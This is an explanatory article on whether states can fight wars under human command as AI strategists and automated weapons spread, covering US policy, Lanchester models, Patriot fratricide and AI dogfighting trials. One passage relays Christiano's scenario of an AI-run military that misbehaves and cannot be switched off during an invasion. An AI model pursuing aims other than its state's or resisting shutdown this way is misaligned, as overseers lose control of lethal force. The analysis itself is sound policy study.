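# Human Commanders, AI Strategists and Automated Weapons: Can a State Still Fight a War Under Human Command?

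## How commanders, staffs and weapons work together

Command is the authority to decide what a military force will do, with responsibility for the result. In today's armed forces, people hold that authority in a chain that runs from a head of government through generals and admirals down to the pilot or sergeant. Software already does much of the work beneath them, such as sorting reports, ranking possible targets and steering missiles. Some analysts expect it to do much more, and argue that a state that keeps people in command will lose to one that relies on an AI strategist and automated weapons. An AI strategist is an AI system that proposes or chooses military plans. Automated weapons carry out some or all of the finding, choosing and attacking of a target without a person steering them. Whether these analysts are right depends a good deal on what commanders and their staffs do, and on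 which parts of that work take the most time.

### One air strike

Imagine a country whose neighbor has occupied one of its provinces. The government decides to seek the province's return through a settlement, without destroying the neighbor's army. A cabinet may take weeks or months to agree on such an aim, and it can reconsider it at any point in the war.

The general in charge turns the aim into a commander's intent, a short statement that gives the purpose and desired outcome of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates. Here it might read, "Cut the occupying army's supplies before winter, so that its government prefers to negotiate." Writing it takes a day or a few days.

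The work then passes to the staff, the officers who handle intelligence, planning, supply and legal advice. They draw up several courses of action, each setting out which forces do what, where and when. One might send bombers against the railway bridge that carries most of the occupier's ammunition, while another might fire long-range missiles at the depots. The officers play out each option against the enemy's likely responses and present the comparison to the general, who picks one, combines two, or tells the staff to start again. A large headquarters may spend weeks on this, but a battalion has only hours. The US Army teaches its commanders to use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest for their subordinates'.

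Suppose the general picks the bridge. Target specialists choose the point to hit and the bomb to use, and they estimate how many civilians the blast could kill. A military lawyer advises, and an officer with authority over that kind of target approves the strike, though a politically delicate target may need approval from a minister or a president. Planners then add the strike to the air tasking order, a daily schedule that matches aircraft to targets. In American practice, each schedule covers one day of flying and takes roughly three days from first guidance to takeoff, so the headquarters always has several in preparation.

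The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The US Air Force counts six: find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target (choose the weapon and get approval), engage and assess. A bridge doesn't move, so the staff has finished most of the chain before anyone takes off. The pilot flies for an hour or two, checks that nothing has changed (a passenger train on the span could be a reason to break off) and releases the bomb, which falls for up to about a minute. Cockpit video gives a first damage report the same day. Analysts with satellite pictures may need another day or more to judge whether the span can be repaired quickly, and the staff may wait weeks to learn whether ammunition is running short at the front. If it isn't, the general has to decide whether to strike again.

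A three-day schedule is too slow for a moving target, so aircraft wait in the air and officers on duty try to complete all six steps in minutes. In April 2003 American forces received a tip that Saddam Hussein was in a building in Baghdad, and a B-1B bomber struck it about 12 minutes after its crew received the target. The strike killed civilians but did not kill Saddam.

### The levels of war and the decision cycle

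Officers sort these decisions into three levels. Tactics are about winning a fight, which here means choosing the route to the bridge, the bomb and the fighters that escort the bombers. Operations link fights into a campaign, so that the bridge falls in the same week as the depots burn and the ground forces attack. Strategy links the campaign to the political aim, which here means judging whether an occupier short of ammunition will negotiate or escalate. Good work at one level can be wasted or even do harm at another. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was a tactical success that brought the United States into a war Japan could not win. An AI strategist could work at any of the three levels, but skill at one does not guarantee skill at another.

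People at every level repeat the same cycle, which John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described as observe, orient, decide, act. They observe by gathering information, and orient by working out what it means in the light of their training, experience and expectations. Boyd thought orienting governed the other steps, since two officers can look at the same radar picture and see different situations. People then decide, act, and observe what their action has changed. Tempo is how quickly a force completes the cycle compared with its opponent. If one side is fast enough, the other gives orders for a situation that has already passed.

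Shorter cycles run inside longer ones. A pilot completes one in seconds, an air headquarters works to a daily rhythm, and a cabinet may need months. In the bridge strike, nearly all the time goes into orienting and deciding. Planning takes 72 hours and the flight takes two, so doubling the aircraft's speed would save one hour, while doubling the staff's speed would save 36. This is part of the appeal of AI in the headquarters, although saving 36 hours may matter little in this case because the bridge will still be there.

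### Recommending, choosing and acting

People often use "military AI" for three different things without distinguishing them. The first is an AI that recommends targets or plans to a person, who then decides. This software is called a decision-support system. The second is an AI that chooses, meaning its selection becomes an order without any person judging it. The third is a weapon that acts by itself, meaning it finds, picks or attacks a target with nobody steering after someone has launched it or switched it on.

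A military can automate command, staff work or weapons without automating the others. For example, software could assign a drone unit its targets for the night, with no officer reviewing the list, while pilots still fly the simplest kind of drone by hand over a video link. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the usual Ukrainian or Russian crew for one such strike at three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who decides to attack. If an AI planning program chose the target instead of that commander, people would still do everything else.

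A general can use an automated weapon without computer advice. She can pick out an enemy warship on a paper chart and send a missile that guides itself over the last kilometers. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically without an AI planner. A program can also recommend a target without an attack following. For example, it may flag a truck as a missile launcher, but a colonel who looks at the picture may disagree and decide not to fire.

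Bondar and Mande similarly distinguish autonomy aboard the drone from autonomy in the software that assigns tasks and targets to hundreds or thousands of drones at once. They argue that the decision to kill is moving from the drone into that software. If so, someone who checks only the weapon for a loss of human control will miss the loss that occurs in the software.

Armed forces already use several kinds of AI. Image-recognition programs pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can write much of the first draft of an intelligence report for an analyst to review, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. In Ukraine, according to CSIS, target recognition and navigation aids aboard drones are routine, and the Ukrainian battle-management system Delta combines a shared map with AI analysis of live video. American headquarters have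 the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and targeting data. Armed forces are also trying out AI tools that draft courses of action. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted in April 2026 that the Defense Department was not publicly known to be using any of the most capable general-purpose models within autonomous weapons.

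### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they can watch the system and stop it, and out of the loop if they take no part once it has started. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, and weapons that select and engage targets with no further intervention have humans out of the loop.

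A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, even though nobody can call it back, because a person selected its target before launch. That person may also select a specific group of targets. Under the Pentagon's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. So the same missile could have a human in the loop when an operator sends it against a particular formation, but not when its orders are to search for any tank of that model.

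The phrases also describe one decision at a time. The pilot over the bridge is in the loop for the release of the bomb, but he has no say in whether bombing bridges will make the neighbor negotiate. If an AI had decided that question, he would see no difference in the cockpit. The term "autonomous weapons" is also unsettled. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of agreement on its meaning a critical gap, and states have no agreed international definition either.

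### What United States policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service points out that the policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, although a number of news reports have said it does. Its main requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

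The US government has deliberately left open how much human judgment is "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, it called the word a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment does not require manual control, and the Congressional Research Service reads it as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, sounds stricter. It says AI may recommend targets and assess risks but should never replace the informed human judgment that must come before anyone authorizes force. Both accounts seem to allow a commander to release an autonomous weapon over one area for one afternoon without ever seeing the individual targets.

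The more concrete rules concern testing and approval. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Operators need controls they can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before the armed forces put them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

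Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend ships, bases or uncrewed vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. Practice may also be looser than the written policy. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covered an October finding by a congressional watchdog that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

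The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. The stated purpose is to keep up with the capabilities of AI while respecting the chain of command. No new version appears to have come out, so the update is overdue unless the department has made it quietly, and the January 2023 text is still the one to go by.

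That text is about weapons, and it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. On an ordinary reading, the last exclusion covers software that only recommends targets or drafts a campaign plan. Bondar and Mande want the department to close the gap by widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs the force. A House draft of the annual defense bill would instead make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including operational planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

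A Senate committee has tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" for the weapons themselves. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft would require human supervision, a means of stopping the system, a fallback to manual control and records of how the system selected its targets. These are mostly features of the machine, which an engineer can check. It is harder to write into law what a person must know or consider before deciding. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would bar the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but the bill does not define that judgment.

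## The argument that human command will lose wars

A government is unlikely to keep rules on human judgment if it expects them to cost it a war, and some writers think they will do exactly that. The bluntest of them is James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College. In *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), Lacey makes three claims about the wars the United States should prepare for:

- AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements.
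- Any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose.
- If both of these are true, officers need to understand war more deeply than ever, because they must give the AI its instructions before the fighting starts.

The claims depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. Lacey argues that when two militaries with AGI fight, the one that slows down for a human decision will see its forces "shattered". He supports this with an imagined battle between millions of drones that isn't based on any wargame or past campaign. Later in the essay he weakens the AGI condition, saying it would make little difference to planners if AGI never arrived, since the US military's data from exercises and simulations will produce a version that is good at war. That may be true, but it is a separate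 forecast and he says little to defend it.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then headed the Alignment Research Center, how AI could take over a government. Christiano described a country whose armed forces already run on AI and whose people can no longer fight a war or repel an invasion without it. If the AI starts to misbehave, the government can't switch off its robot army while another army is invading. He called the details improbable, but thought this was the most likely kind of route to a bad outcome.

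Lacey is writing about a state that has not yet handed over command, and Christiano is writing about one that has, so Christiano could be right even if Lacey is wrong. A state might adopt AI command because it is cheap and convenient, let its officers' skills lapse, and then find that it can't return to human command. Christiano was not recommending the handover. He said that people should not build an AI system if they would not be happy to delegate a war to it.

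### "Battlefield singularity" and "hyperwar"

The idea is at least ten years old. In March 2016, days after the AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, Chen Hanghui of China's Nanjing Army Command College wrote of a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions in combat. Kania (2017) brought the phrase to American readers in *Battlefield Singularity*. In the Chinese account, commanders then move from in the loop to on the loop. Lacey, who also writes of a "battlefield singularity", thinks even a commander on the loop is too slow.

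Kania attributed the idea only to "certain" Chinese military thinkers. She found no formal Chinese military strategy for AI at the time and cited other Chinese authors who warned that AI was not "all powerful".

In the Second World War, "hyperwar" referred to a global conflict with many theaters at once. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, gave the word a new meaning in a 2017 article. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes their definition, a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting and deciding. In their later description, people supply high-level inputs while machines make thousands of decisions as they plan, carry out the plan and adapt it.

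Husain had a commercial interest in AI, but his position was more moderate than the word "hyperwar" suggests. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), he left the decision to start a war with people. He also expected a person to keep approving shots for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflicts. He said that reducing human control too far too soon would put safety at risk, but that keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy.

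Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, accepts much of the prediction but not Lacey's conclusion. In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared the future commander to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but can't intervene in real time. He thinks militaries can still choose how they use the technology, and that human control probably has value even if AI becomes the better thinker.

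### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. A force that decides and acts faster than its opponent usually wins.
2. AI plans battles and campaigns at least as well as officers do.
3. Automated weapons become too numerous and too fast for people to direct.
4. Human review of the AI's choices removes much of the gain from using it.
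5. At least one serious rival will hand command to AI and will not hold back.

The conclusion is that a state which keeps people in command will lose to that rival.

Speed, better planning and larger numbers of weapons are separate advantages, and the argument may not need all of them. Scharre recalls that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went to "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. That worry applies even if AI plans badly. The argument depends more on its premises about review and rivals. If officers can check an AI's plans with little delay or other disadvantage, a state can have the advantages of AI and keep human command. And if no rival hands over command, a human-led state has no AI-commanded opponent to lose to.

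Whether speed wins battles and how well AI plans are questions of fact that wargames, exercises and real wars can at least partly answer. People already disagree about the answers. James Johnson, for example, argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that its spread makes human involvement more important.

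The premise about weapons depends partly on fact and partly on choice. Human attention is limited, but governments decide how many drones to buy and how much direction each one needs. Human review also takes time, but a military chooses what to review, and a general who approves a campaign against bridges loses less time than one who approves every bomb. Whether a rival shows restraint is entirely the rival's choice, though the first state's actions may influence it.

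The argument also assumes that the AI will pursue the aims of the state that uses it, which the list leaves out. Christiano's scenario describes what happens when it doesn't. Even if a state will lose under human command, concluding that it should hand over command requires a further judgment that losing would be worse. That judgment is easier to accept when a country's survival is at stake than in a dispute over one province.

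### Useful, costly or ruinous

Whether AI command is necessary depends on how hard it is for a state to do without it. AI command is merely useful if a state without it can match the advantage through ordinary effort, such as better training or a few more missiles. Forgoing it is harmful but bearable if matching the advantage takes larger sacrifices, such as a much bigger defense budget or heavier losses. Forgoing it is ruinous if no sacrifice the state can bear would make up the disadvantage. Here, "military necessity" refers only to the ruinous case, not to the legal doctrine of the same name.

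Lacey claims that human command would be ruinous. Husain's 2017 position, which saw dangers on both sides, seems closer to calling it a disadvantage, but not a ruinous one. Christiano said that disarming alone would be "very, very expensive", which could mean either. The harm probably also differs between countries. A state with many factories can replace lost drones, while a small one may have to fight with what it has. Husain expected AI to shrink the advantage that rich countries get from years of expensive pilot training, so the United States might have more to lose than a country with less skilled pilots.

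### How many extra weapons would make up for slower command?

A simple model helps to show where costly ends and ruinous begins. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, proposed it in 1914. Blue has $B$ units and Red has $R$. Each Blue unit destroys $b$ Red units per hour, and each Red unit destroys $r$ Blue units. Losses then follow two equations:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB$$

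Dividing one by the other and integrating gives

$$b(B_0^2 - B^2) = r(R_0^2 - R^2),$$

where $B_0$ and $R_0$ are the starting numbers. The two sides wipe each other out if $bB_0^2 = rR_0^2$. This is Lanchester's square law, under which fighting strength equals effectiveness times the square of numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to spread its fire across.

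Suppose Blue keeps human command, Red hands command to an AI, and each has 1,000 identical drones. If AI command makes each Red drone four times as effective, Red destroys all of Blue's drones and has 866 left. Blue would need 2,000 drones to match Red. If AI command makes each Red drone a hundred times as effective, Red loses only about five drones, and Blue would need 10,000 to match it.

Doubling a drone fleet is expensive but possible. Lacey notes that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year and aims to double that within a year. Few countries could build ten times as many drones as a serious rival. By this arithmetic, a fourfold gain would make human command expensive, and a hundredfold gain would make it unaffordable for most states.

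This may be too favorable to Blue, since somebody has to command the extra drones. *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) models battles in which only part of a force can fight at once, and mentions limited command and control as one possible reason. Suppose Blue's officers can direct only 1,000 drones at a time and keep the rest in reserve, out of Red's reach. By the paper's formula, Blue needs 2,500 drones to offset a fourfold gain and 50,500 to offset a hundredfold one. So if people can't direct large numbers of weapons, buying more weapons is a poor substitute for AI command.

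Artillery often fires into an area without aiming at particular units. When both sides fire this way, a force's strength rises only in proportion to its numbers, so Blue needs four times as many units to offset a fourfold gain and a hundred times as many to offset a hundredfold gain.

| Red's gain in effectiveness | Blue's drones if all can fight | Blue's drones if people can direct 1,000 at a time | Blue's drones if fire is unaimed |
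|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 50,500 | 100,000 |

Real battles rarely meet the law's conditions. As Atkinson and colleagues explain, the law requires every unit to be in action from the start, aim its fire, know when it has destroyed a target and find the next one quickly. The loser also has to fight to the last unit. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) adds that the basic model excludes reinforcements.

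In Lebanon in 1982, an Israeli battalion of 30 tanks drove up a narrow mountain road toward the village of Ein-A-Tinna, where about six Syrian tanks were waiting. If the tanks were equally good, the square law would make the Israelis 25 times as strong. But the terrain canceled their advantage in numbers, because only the leading tank could fight at a horseshoe bend. After the Syrians had hit three in a row, the battalion commander retreated, long before he had run out of tanks.

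Lanchester's model also has a poor record against historical data. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018), an early study of Iwo Jima found that the model matched actual American casualties reasonably well, but later studies gave it less support. Johnson (1990), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, concluded that the law did not fit historical data in most cases. In *Lanchester combat models*, Niall MacKay says the fit to the tank battle of Kursk also seems weak. MacKay thinks this is to be expected, because people are unlikely to keep accurate records in the conditions the model describes.

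So the law is better for seeing how numbers and effectiveness trade off than for predicting who wins. It also doesn't show how large the gain from AI command would be. Lacey credits the Maven system with making targeting five times as fast, and the Claude language model with a further tenfold increase. But choosing targets fifty times as fast does not make each missile fifty times as effective. The missile still takes as long to fly, and the launcher may soon run out of missiles. On the other hand, a good AI strategist might win without much attrition, for instance by cutting the enemy's supplies, and the law leaves out this possibility.

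### Winning, deterring and holding out

Lacey's prediction that a military will "lose" could mean at least three things. The military might fail to force its aims on the enemy, fail to deter an attack, or fail to stop the enemy from getting what it came for. The prediction could be right in one of these senses and wrong in another.

The case looks strongest for winning, particularly in the opening battles. But Lacey's second claim is much narrower than it sounds, because he allows that the side that loses the first exchange of strikes may refuse to accept defeat, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either gives in. Soldiers on the ground would then continue the war, still with help from AI.

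Deterrence depends on what an attacker expects to suffer. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) argue that AGI would be a much weaker deterrent without the authority to fire. They still conclude that AI must stay under human control, and they don't resolve the tension. Their worry seems most serious for forces that an enemy could destroy in the first few minutes. A country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can take hours to decide and still threaten devastating retaliation, unless AI helps the enemy find the submarines. Husain raised a related problem in 2017, that AI-guided missiles and defenses would change how many missiles a credible deterrent needs.

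The thesis looks weakest when a defender is trying to hold out, because defenders can hide. Atkinson and colleagues calculate that if an army can't tell live targets from ones it has already destroyed, it needs twice the kill rate of an equally large opponent that aims accurately just to break even. If it also has ten possible hiding places to shoot at for every real fighter, it needs twenty times the kill rate. The Taliban had no air force and could not match American troops in open battle, but they outlasted them and took Kabul in 2021. AI could erode the advantage of hiding, since it already picks people and vehicles out of drone footage.

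The claim that sounds most pessimistic, Christiano's remark about holding out against invasion, is about a country that has already let machines do its fighting. A country that still has trained soldiers, and officers used to commanding them, could fall back on them.

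## When faster decisions win battles

Many people believe that the faster force usually wins. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, predicts that better and faster decisions will be decisive in military competition. But Annett still sees a use for human approval of decisions that commit a country to a course of action, because requiring approval helps to control escalation. The value of speed seems to depend on what takes up the time and what the enemy can do in the meantime.

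### A report six hours old

Paul Scharre uses the American advance on Baghdad in 2003 to explain the advantage of speed. American aircraft bombed Iraqi headquarters and radio links, which slowed reports and orders. Iraqi commanders could still find out where American troops were, but by the time they reacted, the Americans had moved on.

The size of the error depends on the delay and on how fast the enemy moves. Suppose an armored column drives at 10 kilometers an hour, and an order to stop it reaches the defenders six hours after a scout sights it. If the order relies on the position the scout reported, it is wrong by 60 kilometers. Halving the delay reduces the error to 30 kilometers, but the order may be no more useful to the defenders. Against infantry advancing one kilometer an hour, the same delay might not matter much.

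Iraq is weaker evidence for AI command than it looks, because people commanded both armies. The Iraqi government also caused much of its own army's delay. DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, a US military news story, describes a government so fearful and secretive that nobody in it clearly understood its own forces or the threats they faced. Pakistan Link quotes the general who commanded the Republican Guard's Baghdad Division as saying that he still needed permission to move a brigade on April 2 and 3, a week before the city fell. An army could remove that kind of delay without AI by trusting its generals to make such decisions.

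The collapse also had causes other than speed. RAND (2007) studied it mainly through interviews and interrogations of senior Iraqis. DefenceTalk's summary of the study, *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak*, lists a combination of factors, including Saddam's belief that he could avoid a war with the United States, which a faster staff would not have corrected.

### How much of the time is human?

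The time a force needs for one full cycle of observing, deciding and acting is roughly

$$T = M + P + H,$$

where $M$ is machine time (scanning, computing and sending data), $P$ is physical time (flying, sailing and reloading) and $H$ is human time (reading, discussing and approving). If a military takes people out and changes nothing else, the cycle becomes

$$\frac{T}{T-H} = \frac{1}{1-H/T}$$

times as fast. If people account for half of the cycle, removing them doubles its speed. If they account for a tenth, the gain is only 11%. Computer designers know this relation as Amdahl's law. It assumes that the steps follow one another and that the software which replaces the person decides instantly.

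A drone unit might need 60 seconds to find a target, get approval and hit it, with 20 of those seconds spent on approval. Without approval, the cycle takes 40 seconds, so the unit can make 15 attacks in ten minutes instead of ten. If every attack is equally likely to succeed and neither side runs out of drones, then by Lanchester's square law a force that keeps human approval would need about 1,225 drones to match 1,000 drones that attack without it. It would need 1,250 if its officers can direct only 1,000 at a time. Most militaries could probably supply the extra drones.

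Now suppose a warship's staff spends ten minutes choosing a new position, and the ship takes six hours to get there. Removing the staff work would cut the total from 370 minutes to 360, a gain of under 3%. If the ship normally sails at 20 knots, going one knot faster would save more time, 17 minutes.

A missile attack on that ship is different because there is a deadline. If the radar picks up a missile 20 kilometers away and the missile flies at 850 meters per second, the crew has about 24 seconds. Suppose the ship's own interceptors fly at 1,000 meters per second, and the radar and computer need five seconds before each launch. If the ship fires automatically, the interceptor meets the missile 8.5 kilometers away, and if it misses there is time for a second shot. If an officer takes ten seconds to approve the launch, the interceptor meets the missile 3.9 kilometers away and there is no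 time for another. With interceptors that hit 70% of the time, those ten seconds lower the ship's chance of stopping the missile from 91% to 70%. If the officer takes 20 seconds, the missile hits before the ship can fire.

The formula gives the gain in speed but not the value of that gain. If planning took no time, the strike on the railway bridge would be 37 times as fast, by far the largest gain among these cases, but the bridge may have little military value.

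People can also decide in advance. A captain who switches on automatic defense when war looks likely has already made a decision about missiles that nobody has launched yet. The human decision then takes up none of the 24 seconds, but the captain gives up the chance to judge each target.

### Missile defense and the Patriot deaths

Automatic defenses such as the Phalanx gun are decades old, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries have not used the automatic modes widely in war. The best-documented case is Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

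In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, recounts the history of its automatic mode. Patriot's engineers adapted the firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in more crowded skies, and the Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that people could not take part directly in each step of shooting down a Scud, because the process is too complex and too short.

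In the 2003 war, the automatic approach worked as intended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Energy Daily reported that a Royal Air Force inquiry found several contributing failures. The Tornado's encrypted identification signal did not work,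 and the battery lacked the codes to read a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The software also applied generic rules for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, which did not account for the fact that no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

Commanders then wanted a person to take a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Some days later, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that a battery below him was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor flew toward the false missile, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18 that was in the wrong place.

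The Defense Science Board thought the operating procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The two wrongful shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 flights. Because there were some 60 batteries, the board estimated that they might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A system can be right almost every time and still kill its own side's pilots if nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

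The crews' choice to leave the automatic mode on is also easy to understand. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), in lecture slides about Patriot, estimates that a missed missile could cause thousands of deaths and a mistaken launch fewer than ten. A crew that counted only lives, and took the figures as 1,000 and ten, would fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a missile. The larger figure is probably for a chemical or biological warhead. A Scud that hit an American barracks in 1991 killed 28 people, and using 28 deaths instead of 1,000 raises the threshold to about 26%.

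After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to ask for approval. The batteries had no more missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done. The board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and better links between air defense systems. The better equipment and links seem at least as important as adding a person, who would otherwise be looking at the same wrong label. People also make this mistake without automation. In the same war, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its own side had mistaken for an enemy one.

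### AI in the cockpit

Close air combat also leaves little time to think, and AI has progressed from simulators to real fighters in about six years. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Falco, an AI agent from the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It had trained against a league of 102 other AI agents, using at least four billion examples.

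The conditions favored the machine. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* explains that Falco had perfect information about both aircraft. Neither side had to aim and fire a real gun, since a player did damage by keeping the opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long. Falco also won many points with nearly head-on passes, which American training rules forbid because of the risk of collision and which Banger had learned to avoid over more than 2,000 flight hours.

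Speed also explains only part of Falco's win. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while the runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, did so 50 times a second, according to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Lockheed Martin's agent had beaten a graduate of the Air Force's elite F-16 instructor course 5–0, but it lost to Falco. Heron's lead developer credited the win to Falco's smooth control, which required it to plan its path about three seconds ahead. Both agents could react faster than a person, but Falco planned further ahead than its opponent.

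Real flights followed on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard who could switch the AI off. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in early flights against simulated opponents, though the aircraft behaved somewhat differently than in simulation. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and one with a human pilot. The program included 21 test flights, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* describes passes at 1,200 miles per hour with the aircraft less than half a mile apart. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

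Breaking Defense reported that the program's manager, Ryan Hefron, said asking who won didn't necessarily capture the nuance of the tests. So the flights are good evidence that AI can fly a fighter safely at close quarters, but they don't settle whether it beats a good pilot there. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights by 2026, and that the next step was combat beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar and fire missiles from many kilometers away.

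Sweden's Saab had already started on that. On June 3, 2025, an AI agent called Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen D. DefenseMirror's *Saab Tests AI Co-Pilot in Gripen Fighter Jet for First Time* explains that the testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the data that headquarters would normally supply. Saab (2025) says Centaur maneuvered the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. In November 2026, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that Saab had flown its own agents in similar scenarios, again without giving scores.

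American tests have dealt with part of the "perfect information" problem. In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was also flying a standard F-16 with an add-on kit, which lets the pilot take back control with a switch. The program manager, James Valpiani, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the "extreme fog and friction" of war.

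The US Air Force also plans to buy at least 500 uncrewed jets by 2032 to fly alongside its crewed fighters (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The two models on order fired their first air-to-air missiles in July and November 2026, both at digital targets. The Air Force insists that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*).

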